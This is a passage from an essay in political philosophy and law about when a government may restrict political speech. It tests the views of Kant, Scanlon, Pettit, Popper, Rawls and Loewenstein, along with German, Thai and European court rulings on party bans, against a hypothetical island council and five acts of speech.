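Kant considers a similar case, in which an assembly of clergy swears to keep one creed for ever. He calls such a contract null and void, even if parliaments and peace treaties confirm it, because one age may not prevent the next from correcting its mistakes. He won't allow a ban on publicly questioning an arrangement, even for one man's lifetime. But he accepts a provisional order for a short, fixed time, as long as people may criticise it in print.

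Kant thus lets people limit what they will do, but not what they may discuss. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its democratic principles, yet a German professor can publish an article arguing that this clause is a mistake. The islanders could similarly agree to hold no vote on the council for five years, provided they remained free to argue about the council during that time.

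This may be too strict, since people often promise to keep quiet, and Kant once did so himself. In 1794 King Frederick William II reprimanded him for his writings on religion, and Kant promised, "as Your Majesty's most loyal subject", to publish nothing more on it. When the king died in 1797, Kant considered himself released, and he later explained that he had chosen that phrase so that the promise would end with the king's life.

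But Kant's promise bound only himself, while a vote by the islanders would also bind those who voted against it and, if it lasted, children not yet born. According to the MIT notes, Scanlon's early theory may have left room for people to consent to protection from false information, if the consent was real and they could review the arrangement. A short truce on campaigning might meet those conditions, but a truce that nobody may criticise would not, because the islanders couldn't review it together.

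### The five acts

Kant, Scanlon and Shiffrin would all leave the reader in act 1 alone. Scanlon would protect the seminar in act 2, at least from restriction on the ground that it spreads false beliefs. Kant would also protect it, unless the teacher gave it as the council's employee.

The campaign in act 3 has a practical aim, but it does not fall under Kant's prohibition, because the island's law provides for the vote and the campaigners are using the constitution, not resisting it. Without such a law, Kant would probably tell them to publish their arguments and wait for the council to reform itself. Scanlon would protect the campaign, though under his later view the council could cite the danger of war against it.

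Kant and Scanlon disagree most about the pamphlet in act 4. Kant thinks force against the supreme authority is never justified, and he counts incitement to violent discontent among the worst crimes, so he would let the council punish the writer. In 1972, Scanlon would have protected the pamphlet because it gives readers reasons and leaves the decision to them. Later, he would have asked how likely the pamphlet was to start a war and what else the council would suppress if it had the power to stop the pamphlet.

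Kant would punish the speaker in act 5. Under the Millian Principle, the council could stop her if she was giving a signal or had whipped the crowd into a frenzy, but perhaps not if she was winning a calm argument.

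## Why a kind ruler is not enough: freedom as non-domination

Kant and Scanlon object when the council closes the seminar. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, thinks the islanders may have a complaint even while the seminar is open, if it is open only because the council chooses to allow it. Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, which is named after the Roman republic and is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

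The theory starts from a slave with a kind master who never punishes him, gives him no orders and lets him say what he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free for as long as his luck lasts. The Romans disagreed. As Pettit (2018), in *Two Concepts of Free Speech*, points out, the slave who congratulates himself on his freedom is a figure of fun in their comedies. Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, wrote that whoever serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is as much a slave as someone who serves the worst. The slave does what he wants only while his master is willing, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. (Robert Sparrow has since made a similar argument about a friendly superintelligence.)

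In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving you about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates you if they have the power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Pettit calls this power arbitrary, meaning only that it is unchecked. The council might therefore hold arbitrary power even if it has excellent reasons for everything it does.

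Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating and moving house, which everyone can enjoy at the same time. He thinks these liberties have enough protection if people can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

Isaiah Berlin, who defended freedom as non-interference, compared a free person to someone facing open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. He may leave them open for years, but if you have to keep him in a good mood, where you go depends on his will.

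One person can also interfere with another without dominating him. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his instructions. By the same reasoning, a law that the islanders control can restrict them without making anyone their master.

### Two equally kind councils

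The council could be checked or unchecked. Both versions keep the peace, feed everyone and let the teacher hold her seminar every Thursday. The checked council would have to pass a law to close the seminar, and judges it cannot dismiss could strike that law down. The islanders could also call a vote to replace the council. The unchecked council could close the seminar by sending the caretaker a note, and the islanders could vote to replace it only if it agreed.

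An observer might see no difference between the two seminars over a whole year. On Berlin's view the two teachers have been equally free, but on Pettit's view only the teacher under the checked council has been free. The other teacher has a reason to stay on good terms with the councillors, and perhaps to drop her lecture on how they came to power.

Suppose the unchecked council closes the seminar, hears complaints and reopens it out of kindness. The British Parliament did something similar in 1766, when it repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but still claimed the power to tax them. The clergyman Richard Price thought Parliament was still the colonies' master, even if a kind one.

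Pettit thinks people can use elections and contestation to prevent their government from dominating them. Contestation means challenging the government in the courts, in the press or in the streets. The system doesn't have to give everyone what they want. If the checked council builds a prison next to an islander's house, she may be furious, but she should have good reason to think the decision was just bad luck and not a sign that the authorities were hostile or indifferent to her.

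Suppose that in a dangerous month the checked council bans the seminar. The teacher can sue, her friends can write that the ban is foolish, and voters can remove the councillors who proposed it. The ban is interference, but the islanders still have some control over it. If the council then forbids all discussion of replacing the council, including the lawsuit and the campaign for a vote, it becomes the unchecked council. Even a harsh ban on fishing would leave the islanders just as able to remove the people who imposed it.

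The islanders might still have a legal right to vote, but they would find it hard to use. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) list three conditions a group must meet before it can act together. Its members must want the same thing, each must know that the others want it, and they must know of a plan for getting it. Their list was a reply to a different objection, but it also explains how this ban would hinder the islanders. Even if nine islanders in ten would like a new council, each may believe that hardly anyone agrees, and nobody can safely propose a day for the vote.

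### What protection adds to tolerance

Pettit applies the same distinction to speech, which is unhindered if nobody stops it and protected if the law obstructs or penalises anyone who tries to. If the teacher's rich uncle paid the councillors to leave her alone, he would make interference less likely but would not protect her, because they could turn down the money. A legal right that the council could withdraw at will would protect her from her neighbours but not from the council.

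One benefit of legal protection is status. Everyone knows that the teacher may speak, and knows that everyone else knows it, so she needs no courage or charm to do so. Another benefit is that people become responsible for what they say. An islander who praises the council under a law that protects speech can't later claim that she had no choice.

The benefit that should interest the council most is that people's silence becomes more informative. A year without criticism of the checked council is some evidence that people are content. Under the unchecked council, people might instead be silent because they doubt that the council's kindness would survive criticism, so the councillors can interpret the silence however they please. Pettit gives the extreme example of North Korea, where the authorities can present the silence of people who dare not speak as agreement or even adoration.

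Pettit probably overstates what silence shows when speech is protected, since people also keep quiet because they are tired or because their neighbours would shun them. Protection rules out only fear of the authorities as a reason for silence. But that is the reason a council most needs to rule out if it wants to know whether the islanders accept its rule.

Pettit accepts laws against defamation and against speech that endangers public order. He would also stop the kind of anonymous political speech now common on social media, because nobody can hold the speaker to account. Banning anonymity seems sensible where the law already protects critics, but the unchecked council could use the ban to identify and punish them. Even James Madison, whose ideas about dividing power Lovett and Pettit draw on, published his *Federalist* essays under a pseudonym.

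### Whether only the odds matter

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that someone's unused power makes you unfree. They define freedom by what you can do, now and in the future, with each possibility weighted by how likely others are to prevent it. They also count combinations of actions. A slave who may speak frankly only if he bows first can't both speak frankly and refuse to bow, so he is less free than he seems.

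This explains what is wrong with most kind masters, but not with one who will never interfere, however the slave behaves. As Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that the slave's unfreedom then depends on the facts about his master. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free.

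Pettit finds it absurd that anyone could become free by charming the powerful. Carter and Kramer can answer that people who have to be charming have already lost some combinations of actions. In the case of the giant, who needs no charming, the two sides seem to disagree mostly about how to use the word "freedom". Carter (2008) says in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that he and Kramer were disputing the meaning of freedom, not the political measures republicans recommend.

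If Carter and Kramer are right, a reliably kind council that leaves the seminar alone doesn't make the islanders less free, even if nobody can challenge it. But the ban reduces their freedom on any of these definitions, even if the council means well, because it threatens people with punishment for teaching a class.

But Carter and Kramer's approach gives the council a better defence than Pettit's. A civil war would stop the islanders from doing nearly everything they now do, so a ban that made war much less likely could leave them freer overall. The case against the ban then depends on the probabilities, including how likely the councillors and their successors are to stay kind once nobody may discuss replacing them. The islanders might reasonably think the present council very kind and still know nothing about its successors.

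### Who checks the people?

Thomas Simpson argues that nobody can have the freedom Pettit describes, because a people strong enough to resist the government is also strong enough to overpower any one of its members. So either the government dominates each person or the rest of the people do.

Simpson asks the reader to imagine a young Dalit (a member of the castes once called untouchable) drawing water from a village well that upper-caste families also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single attacker could stop him. If one angry man looks for a partner, the Dalit's safety depends on whether anyone joins in. If every villager comes to reject caste, the Dalit no longer thinks about the danger, but only the villagers' convictions have changed. Pettit doesn't accept a master's good convictions as protection, so Simpson concludes that the villagers must still dominate him.

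Lovett and Pettit answer that people who could become a gang are not yet a gang. Two strangers who live beside a park may each want to attack a woman who runs there, but neither knows about the other, and asking around would be risky. Until they find each other and make a plan, they have no power over her. People can be ready to resist a government that breaks the constitution and still be unable to gang up on a random neighbour, because anyone who proposed it would meet with disgust.

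Niko Kolodny raises a further problem: if the people keep the government from attacking someone, they could also stop and let it attack. Pettit replies that the people have plans for checking a government but no joint plan for ceasing to check it, just as drivers who follow the rules of the road have no joint plan for abandoning them. This reply is less convincing, because doing nothing takes very little planning. In 1942 the United States government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and the public largely let it happen.

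On the island, Lovett and Pettit's answer is also weaker than it would be in a settled country. Members of the old factions know each other and have fought side by side, so they may need only a signal to act. Lovett and Pettit praise governments that make it harder for violent groups to organise, and the council could say that its ban does this. But the ban also makes it harder for peaceful islanders to organise a vote, and the council could hinder the factions more directly by seizing their weapons and breaking up their militias.

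In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) concludes that republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for us to be sure. If Simpson is right that it is impossible, he weakens the case against a kind ruler more than Carter and Kramer do. He concludes that people's freedom must rest partly on the self-restraint of others, in which case a council with enough self-restraint might leave the islanders free.

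He does not conclude that citizens should leave politics to such a council. The virtue he means includes fair-minded political engagement by citizens as well as dedicated service by leaders, and islanders who aren't allowed to discuss who should govern them can't get much practice at such engagement.

### Masters and superiors

Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection against invasion and an objection to social hierarchy. He thinks the real complaint against the kind master is that the slave is his inferior.

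According to Pettit, Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) holds that someone with power over you need not be your superior if other facts temper that power, for example if it is brief or easy to escape. On this account, officials should use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own rules and answer to the people they govern. Everyone should also have an equal opportunity for informed influence over what officials do.

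Pettit replies with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law and custom of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed toward her and regretting his power. Pettit thinks Nora would still have a complaint and that the law should take Torvald's power away.

If Kolodny is right, most of the case against banning discussion of the constitution still holds, because the councillors can discuss it at their own meetings and act on their conclusions, while the teacher may not even raise it. She can point to particular people who have a say that she lacks. The council could weaken this complaint by keeping the ban short and obeying it too. Kolodny also leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary when the other conditions hold. Under his theory, a brief ban that binds everyone might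 therefore be excusable, but a permanent ban that binds only the governed probably would not be.

### The republican verdicts

Pettit would give the reader in act 1 and the teacher in act 2 a legal right to carry on, enforced by someone other than the council. For him it isn't enough that the council has never troubled them.

He has most reason to protect the campaign in act 3, because the islanders can use it to remove the council. Carter, Kramer and Simpson give no reason to forbid it unless it would probably bring back the war. On Kolodny's view, it helps keep the councillors from being anyone's superiors.

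The pamphlet in act 4 is a harder case. Lovett and Pettit want citizens to be ready to resist a government that overthrows the constitution, and people can hardly be ready for something they may not discuss. A pamphlet that justifies force if the council ever cancels the vote therefore deserves protection. If the writer defends force against a council that the islanders could vote out, Pettit's exception for speech that endangers public order might apply, as long as the writer could challenge the decision in court. Sidney's case shows the danger of leaving that decision to the ruler. He was beheaded after an English court convicted him of treason in 1683, partly on the evidence of an unpublished manuscript from his study that defended resistance to kings.

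The checked council may stop the speaker in act 5 because the islanders can replace the council without using force. The unchecked council may still protect the people inside the hall from injury, but it can't tell the crowd to wait for a vote it will never allow.

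## Democracies that restrict their declared opponents

Islanders who can vote the council out can also vote in a party that never intends to hold another election, and would then lose their freedom to choose a government. Some democracies take a middle position to prevent this. They hold that an order may restrict only people who would abolish the freedom to choose between orders. Political scientists call a democracy that restricts parties or speech on this ground a militant democracy.

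Hobbes would protect whoever rules, while a militant democrat protects the means by which people can replace their rulers. On the island, that means protecting the vote, not the council. The distinction is clear in theory, but governments have used militant democracy against neo-Nazis and against a party that wanted shorter prison sentences for insulting a king.

### Popper's condition

Karl Popper, whose "open society" Kendall attacked, gave the best-known version of the argument in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called it the paradox of tolerance and wrote that if a tolerant society won't defend itself against intolerant people, they will destroy it and tolerance with it.

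People who cite Popper's note often leave out its condition, which *On the Paradox of Tolerance* quotes. Popper thought it unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as arguments can answer them and public opinion can keep them in check. He claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers may refuse to argue. Their leaders may forbid them to listen to reasons and teach them to reply with "fists or pistols".

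On this account, how a movement treats argument matters most. Popper would let an islander tell the seminar that elections are a mistake and then take questions, but he would suppress a gang's attacks on people on their way there.

The note ends more harshly. Popper says, as quoted in Deeshaa's *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015), that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime, like incitement to murder. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to argue first, since preaching is only talk. The most charitable reading is that Popper wanted a democracy to hold this power in reserve, and that his earlier sentences explain when to use it. Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, complains that a popular cartoon mixes real quotations from Popper with misleading paraphrases, and that writers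 have used the paradox to argue for outlawing a German party and banning protests in France.

Popper also described a paradox of democracy, which is closer to the island's problem: a majority can vote to hand power to a tyrant. He had lived through the German parliament's vote to give its powers to Hitler's cabinet, as two scholars note in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025). He answered that democracy consists of institutions that let people remove their rulers without bloodshed, rather than a majority's right to do as it likes, and that a democrat may defend those institutions even against a majority. This is a better basis for the middle position than tolerance because it identifies what needs protecting.

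### Interfering with interference

Godfrey-Smith thinks the paradox of tolerance disappears once we distinguish levels of tolerance, an idea he developed with Ben Kerr. For example, people who leave other adults free to choose their sexual partners show first-order tolerance. Second-order tolerance would mean also leaving alone anyone who harasses those adults for their choices. Countries with anti-discrimination laws are tolerant at the first level and intolerant at the second. Popper and Rawls saw this as a compromise of tolerance, but Godfrey-Smith disagrees because the law stops one person from interfering with another's choice.

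A state can protect a lecture by removing people who try to drown it out and still be consistent. Some positions are contradictory, though, such as a homophobe's refusal to tolerate homophobes.

The model is less helpful to a state that wants to ban peaceful opponents. Godfrey-Smith defines interference as coercion or constraint, such as harming people, threatening them or using the law against them. Giving someone reasons in a civil way doesn't count. So a council that arrests an islander for arguing that elections should be abolished is interfering with someone who hasn't interfered with anybody. To justify the arrest, the council would have to predict that she and her friends will interfere with everyone if they win, and it may be wrong.

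Godfrey-Smith also finds that if the only purpose of higher-level policies is to protect freedom at the lowest level, the defensible policies soon become very intolerant at the higher levels. This should worry militant democrats, because a government that reasons this way could start by restricting a party that threatens elections, then the people who fund it, and then the newspapers that defend its right to exist.

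### Rawls and the intolerant sect

John Rawls discussed the problem in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using the example of a religious sect that would suppress other faiths if it could. He argued that the sect could not complain if others suppressed it, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. But he denied that this gives others a right to suppress it, because its members are still citizens under a just constitution, with the same liberties as everyone else. In his view, others may restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

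The island's council meets half of this test. Its members sincerely believe that debate will bring back the war, but they would also need good reason to believe it.

Rawls expected that members of an intolerant sect would often come to value freedom after living with it for a while, unless the sect started out very strong or grew too fast. Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People*, calls this empirically dubious because a group that stays on the fringe may feel alienated and become more radical. Both happen, and Rawls gave no evidence about which is more common.

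Medina's main objection is that Rawls's later defence of free political speech gives two rules for when the state may restrict it, and the rules seem to conflict. Rawls accepts the American rule that the state may punish incitement, but he also says it may suspend free political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can't work or take the steps needed to save themselves. Inciting a lynching in a politically stable year does not cause a constitutional crisis, so Medina thinks Rawls can't hold both views along with his broad protection for subversive advocacy.

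Rawls can probably answer this. If the police stop one speaker from starting a riot, everyone is still free to argue for revolution afterward, so he can treat that as ordinary law enforcement and keep the crisis condition for laws that silence a doctrine altogether. Medina's practical objection, that a democracy that waits for a crisis may have waited too long, is harder to answer. Medina cites Germany's Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic as examples.

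### Loewenstein's case for fighting back

Karl Loewenstein made the same complaint at the time. He was a German jurist of Jewish descent who left for the United States after the Nazis took power. His two 1937 articles introduced the term "militant democracy".

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), Loewenstein argued that fascism was a technique for taking power and had no serious programme. Fascists formed a legal party and used their democratic rights, including free speech and seats in parliament, to discredit the system and make it unworkable. Meanwhile they drilled their followers in uniform, which frightened opponents and thrilled recruits. Loewenstein thought democracies couldn't compete with fascists in stirring up emotion, so they had to use legislation instead.

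Most of the laws that *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* surveys dealt with organised intimidation. Sweden, Norway and Denmark banned political uniforms in 1933, and Britain did so in 1936 after disturbances involving Oswald Mosley's Blackshirts. Other laws prohibited private armies, restricted weapons, or protected meetings from disruption. None of these laws would stop anyone from arguing for a political position.

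But Loewenstein also approved of laws against disparaging a country's political institutions or defaming its president, though he admitted that the line between slander and justified criticism was "exceedingly dim". A council could use such a law to close the seminar in its first week.

Loewenstein took seriously the objection that governments can't suppress ideas. Germany, for example, outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats recovered as soon as the law lapsed. He replied that socialism was an idea, while fascism was only a technique. Historians who find a real ideology in fascism would reject this. Even if he was right, his reply doesn't justify banning opponents who do have ideas, as the people in the seminar plainly do.

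Loewenstein's history is more complicated than his conclusion. By his own account, Bavaria openly defied Weimar's law to protect the republic, judges weakened it, and a national ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932. This helps explain why the restrictions failed, but it suggests that the republic lacked loyal officials more than it lacked powers. Judges who disliked the republic would hardly have used stronger powers to save it. Spain is also a weak example. Loewenstein lists it among the countries that had made it an offence to disparage their institutions, but its republic fell in a war that began with a military rising in 1936.

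### Four governments with the same powers

Loewenstein's most useful evidence is his comparison of governments that did fight back.

- **Finland** drove the Communists out of politics in 1930, under pressure from a nationalist movement, the Lapuans. When the Lapuans rebelled in 1932, the government used the same laws against them. It then let a fascist party compete without uniforms or a militia, and in 1937 a new president took office after an ordinary election.
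- **Czechoslovakia** gave its government power to dissolve subversive parties in 1933, but a court had the final say. The country kept holding competitive elections until Germany began to dismember it in 1938.
- **Austria** outlawed subversive movements in 1933 under its chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss. In February 1934 Dollfuss crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state.
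- **Estonia** put down a far-right movement in 1934. Its leader, Konstantin Päts, took almost unlimited power and left only his own party in existence.

Loewenstein condemned Dollfuss but admired Päts. Three years after the emergency began in Estonia, he still called the suspension of constitutional government there clearly transitional and expected democracy to return. Päts had still not allowed the other parties back when the Soviet Union annexed the country in 1940. Loewenstein, a leading expert on the subject, had mistaken a dictatorship for a democracy defending itself.

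Part of the problem was that he had no clear account of what made the measures right. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* criticises him for giving the idea no systematic moral justification and for his willingness to speak of "authoritarian" democracy. At the end of his second article, he describes the democracy he wants as disciplined authority, applied by liberal-minded men for liberal ends, and most of that description would also fit rule by Plato's guardians.

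### The German rule

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, provides for militant democracy under the control of judges. Article 21 makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the government or either chamber of parliament can apply for a ban. The Federal Constitutional Court decides, and six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree. Article 18 also lets the Court take away an individual's right to free expression if they use it to fight that order, but the Court has never done so.

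In 1956 the Court banned the Communist Party of Germany, which had won 2.2 per cent of the vote three years earlier. The judges said that a party could lawfully reject the principles of the free democratic order unless it also took an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards that order, meaning that it worked to bring the order down. They added that they were not judging Marxism-Leninism as a scholarly theory, so a professor could still teach that liberal democracy would collapse.

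The distinction is sensible, but the Court applied it strictly. Much of its evidence for a combative attitude came from the party's own texts and propaganda. The judges also held that the party's chance of success was irrelevant, so Germany could ban a party that posed no danger for the foreseeable future.

In 2017, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court changed its rule for banning parties to require weighty evidence that the party could possibly succeed. The case concerned the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small neo-Nazi party. The judges found that the NPD was working systematically to replace the constitutional order with a state based on ethnic descent, which would violate human dignity. But the party had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament, and the Court refused to ban it because there was no weighty evidence that it could succeed. Parliament then amended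 the Basic Law so that the Court could cut off public funding to such parties, and in 2024 the Court cut off funding to the NPD's successor for six years.

The judges also narrowed the meaning of the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. They excluded republican and federal government because a constitutional monarchy can also be a free democracy. A German party may therefore campaign for a constitutional monarchy. The Court came close to protecting people's freedom to choose a political order without deciding which one they should choose.

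Under the 2017 rule, a state has to leave a hostile party alone while it is weak, but once the party is strong, banning it would deprive a large part of the electorate of its choice. *Történelmi vita a Bundestagban az AfD betiltásáról* (Magyar Nemzet, 2025) reports the Green politician Renate Künast's complaint in parliament that it can't be right for the NPD to be too small to ban and another party too big. But the older rule let judges ban parties that voters had already rejected, which did less to protect anyone.

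### The argument over the AfD

The other party Künast mentioned was Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013. By late 2026 it led national opinion polls, according to The Times of Israel's *Germany’s far-right AfD seeks to install its first state premier, cementing rise*. In September it won 43.8 per cent of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, as Stritzel reports in *Germany*, which left it three seats short of a majority. The state parliament was due to vote on 8 December on whether to make Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's candidate, the party's first state premier.

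The AfD has a chance of achieving its aims, which the judges said the NPD did not. The dispute is about what those aims are. In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as a confirmed right-wing extremist group. In February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne suspended that classification until the main hearing, which is to begin on 10 March 2027. News.at's *Gutachten* reports that the Cologne judges were sufficiently certain that some people in the party were working against the free democratic order, but not that those people determined the character of the party as a whole.

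Courts have been less favourable to the AfD in cases involving its state branches. Judges in Lüneburg provisionally upheld the intelligence service's stricter classification of the party in Lower Saxony, finding evidence of a racist idea of who belongs to the people (MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026)). In Saxony-Anhalt, courts upheld police decisions to withdraw the gun licences of three members or supporters. According to Meyer and Rinderknecht, in *Kein Waffenschein für AfD-Mitglieder in Sachsen-Anhalt*, the lower court held that gradually undermining the constitutional order or systematically degrading groups of people is enough to show a combative attitude to the constitution, even without violence.

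That may be a fair test for gun licences, but it would be a worrying one for party bans, because a party can do both of these things largely by making speeches. The distinction the judges drew in 1956 between holding a doctrine and fighting the order would then mean little.

In June 2026 the Society for Civil Rights, a non-governmental organisation, published a 1,500-page report that calls the AfD unconstitutional and says an application to ban it would probably succeed (Towfigh Nia's *German legal opinion says far-right AfD party is unconstitutional* (2026)). More than 1,000 lawyers and judges then signed a letter asking for an application. But by early December nobody with the right to apply had done so, and the federal and state interior ministers had met without agreeing on the issue. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, wanted the case examined systematically. Thorsten Frei, who leads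 the Christian Democrats in parliament, replied that a judgment in the AfD's favour would give the party a seal of approval (Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesjustizministerin Hubig (SPD) dringt auf Klarheit über AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026)).

Much of the case against the AfD is about human dignity, so it goes beyond the middle position stated at the start of this section. Taking away some citizens' votes because of their ancestry would clearly abolish their freedom to choose a government. The report also accuses AfD politicians of wanting to prosecute their opponents for political reasons, which would threaten that freedom for everyone. But if a party treated Muslims with contempt and left elections alone, one could want laws to protect Muslims from it and still think its supporters were entitled to vote for it.

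### Means and ends in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights reviews party bans in countries that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. In 1998 it ruled on the United Communist Party of Turkey, which Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved in 1991, before the party had really started work. The Turkish court objected to the word "communist" in the party's name and to how its programme described the Kurds. The European Court found unanimously that Turkey had violated freedom of association. It said a state can't dissolve a party merely for wanting to discuss the situation of part of the population in public and look for democratic solutions.

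Later that year, in a case about Turkey's Socialist Party, the judges added that a programme can conflict with a state's existing structures and still be compatible with democracy. This means a proposal to abolish the island's council isn't undemocratic just because the council is the existing government.

The European Court of Human Rights gave its fullest test in 2003, in the case of Refah Partisi (Welfare Party), a Turkish Islamist party. Under this test, a party may campaign to change a country's laws and constitution only if it uses lawful and democratic means and the change is itself compatible with fundamental democratic principles. Refah had been the largest party in parliament and had led a coalition government. Its leaders had called for separate legal systems for different religious communities, some had called for Islamic law, and some had spoken of using force. The judges unanimously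 upheld Turkey's decision to dissolve the party. They held that a state may act before a party takes power and carries out its plans, provided that the danger is well enough established and near enough.

The test is a good one, but Refah is an awkward example of it. The party's official programme contained none of these proposals, so the judges inferred its aims from speeches, some of them several years old. The Turkish army had also pressured Refah's prime minister out of office in 1997, before the party was dissolved. Whatever Refah would have done to Turkish democracy, generals whom voters could not remove had already forced out an elected government.

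### Thailand dissolves Move Forward

Section 112 of Thailand's criminal code punishes insults to the king, the queen, the heir or the regent with three to fifteen years in prison for each offence. In 2021, 44 members of parliament from the Move Forward party proposed a bill to shorten the sentences, protect honest criticism, and allow only the royal household to bring a complaint. The party campaigned on the issue and won the most seats in the 2023 election, but senators appointed by the former military government kept its leader from becoming prime minister.

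In January 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the party's campaign was an attempt to overthrow "the democratic regime with the King as Head of State" and ordered it to stop. In August the judges unanimously dissolved the party and banned its executives from politics for ten years.

Move Forward would pass both parts of the Strasbourg test. It proposed a bill in parliament and asked people to vote for it, and the bill would not have changed how elections work. The party did not propose to abolish the monarchy. Thailand's constitution makes the king part of the democratic order and forbids anyone to use their rights to overthrow that order, so the judges could say they were applying it. If so, they were protecting one particular order, down to the length of a prison sentence, rather than people's freedom to choose one.

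The party's remaining members of parliament formed the People's Party within days. In September 2025 it helped Anutin Charnvirakul, a conservative, become prime minister in exchange for an early election and steps towards a new constitution. It left the royal defamation law out of its campaign for that election, held in February 2026, and finished second to Anutin's party. The country's anti-corruption commission also pursued the 44 politicians who had proposed the original bill, alleging a breach of ethics that can bring a lifetime ban from office. The party's supporters still have a party to vote for, but its politicians have good reason not to raise the defamation law again.

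### Defending the vote or defending the rulers

A court's approval makes a ban legitimate only if the judges are independent of the people who benefit from it. In Germany the established parties can apply to ban a rival, but the NPD case shows that they can lose. Thailand also has a constitutional court with final authority, which Schupmann counts among the three basic features of militant democracy. But its judges need the approval of the Senate, which the former military government had appointed. The court has also dissolved several parties that beat or threatened the country's conservative establishment, including Move Forward's predecessor in 2020.

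It also matters whether a government would use the rule against its friends. Finland's government did so when it used its anti-communist laws against the nationalists who had demanded them. Loewenstein criticised the Swiss government's bill of December 1936 for naming only the Communist Party as dangerous, which he called a wholly unjustified discrimination. But a law written in general terms is little evidence of impartiality if the authorities enforce it against only one side.

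The most useful test seems to be whether voters could have reversed the banned party's changes at the next election. They could have restored Thailand's longer sentences, but they couldn't have voted the Nazis out in 1937. The island's council would fail this test if it banned the campaign to replace it by a lawful vote. The islanders campaigning for that vote are using the freedom that militant democracy exists to protect, and a ban would do more to abolish that freedom than anything they have proposed.

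The council could reply that its opponents are lying and would cancel all further votes once in power. Some parties do lie about this, so the claim might be true, but any government can make it about any rival. The council would need evidence from what its opponents have done or told their followers, and someone other than the council would have to judge that evidence.

Even then, a ban may be the wrong remedy for a party with wide support. A democracy can also make itself harder to abolish, for example by making it difficult to change election dates or dismiss judges. These rules constrain whichever party wins, without silencing anyone. They can fail against a government willing to break them, as Weimar's did, so they reduce the need for party bans but don't quite eliminate it.

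### Verdicts on the five acts

Militant democrats have no reason to restrict the reader in act 1. They should also allow the seminar in act 2, even if the teacher thinks elections are a mistake, because she is engaging in rational argument, as Popper asked intolerant people to do. Loewenstein's laws against disparaging institutions could apply to her, which is a good reason not to adopt them.

The campaign in act 3 deserves special protection, unless the campaigners intend to make their own removal impossible. In that case, Popper would first try to beat them in argument. The German judges would ask whether they are actively working towards that aim and have some chance of achieving it, and the Strasbourg judges would ask how near the danger is.

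The verdict on the pamphlet in act 4 depends on what the force would be for. Since 1968 Germany's Basic Law has given all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. A writer who says that force will be justified if the council ever cancels the vote is claiming roughly the same right. If she wants force to install rulers nobody can remove, the council may act against an armed group that forms around her. Rawls would probably not conclude from the pamphlet alone that the institutions of liberty were in danger, though he might on an island just out of a civil war.

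All of them would stop the speaker in act 5. Loewenstein would have tried to intervene sooner by forbidding the speaker's followers to arm themselves and drill in uniform. Everyone could still have discussed whether the council should govern.

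## How dangerous must political talk be before it may be stopped?

Between 1956 and 2017, Germany's Constitutional Court changed its position on whether a party must be dangerous before the court may ban it. American judges argued over a similar question from 1919 to 1969, mostly in cases about leaflets and speeches. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, but most justices thought some political talk was dangerous enough to punish. They disagreed about how likely the harm had to be and how soon it had to come.

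### Leaflets, a speech and a manifesto

In 1917 the socialist Charles Schenck had some 15,000 leaflets printed against military conscription. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1919. Justice Holmes, writing for a unanimous court, said the question was whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent. The test was less demanding than it sounds, because the evil was only that some men might disobey orders or refuse to enlist. According to *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the most inciting sentence in the leaflet told readers to do their share to uphold the people's rights.

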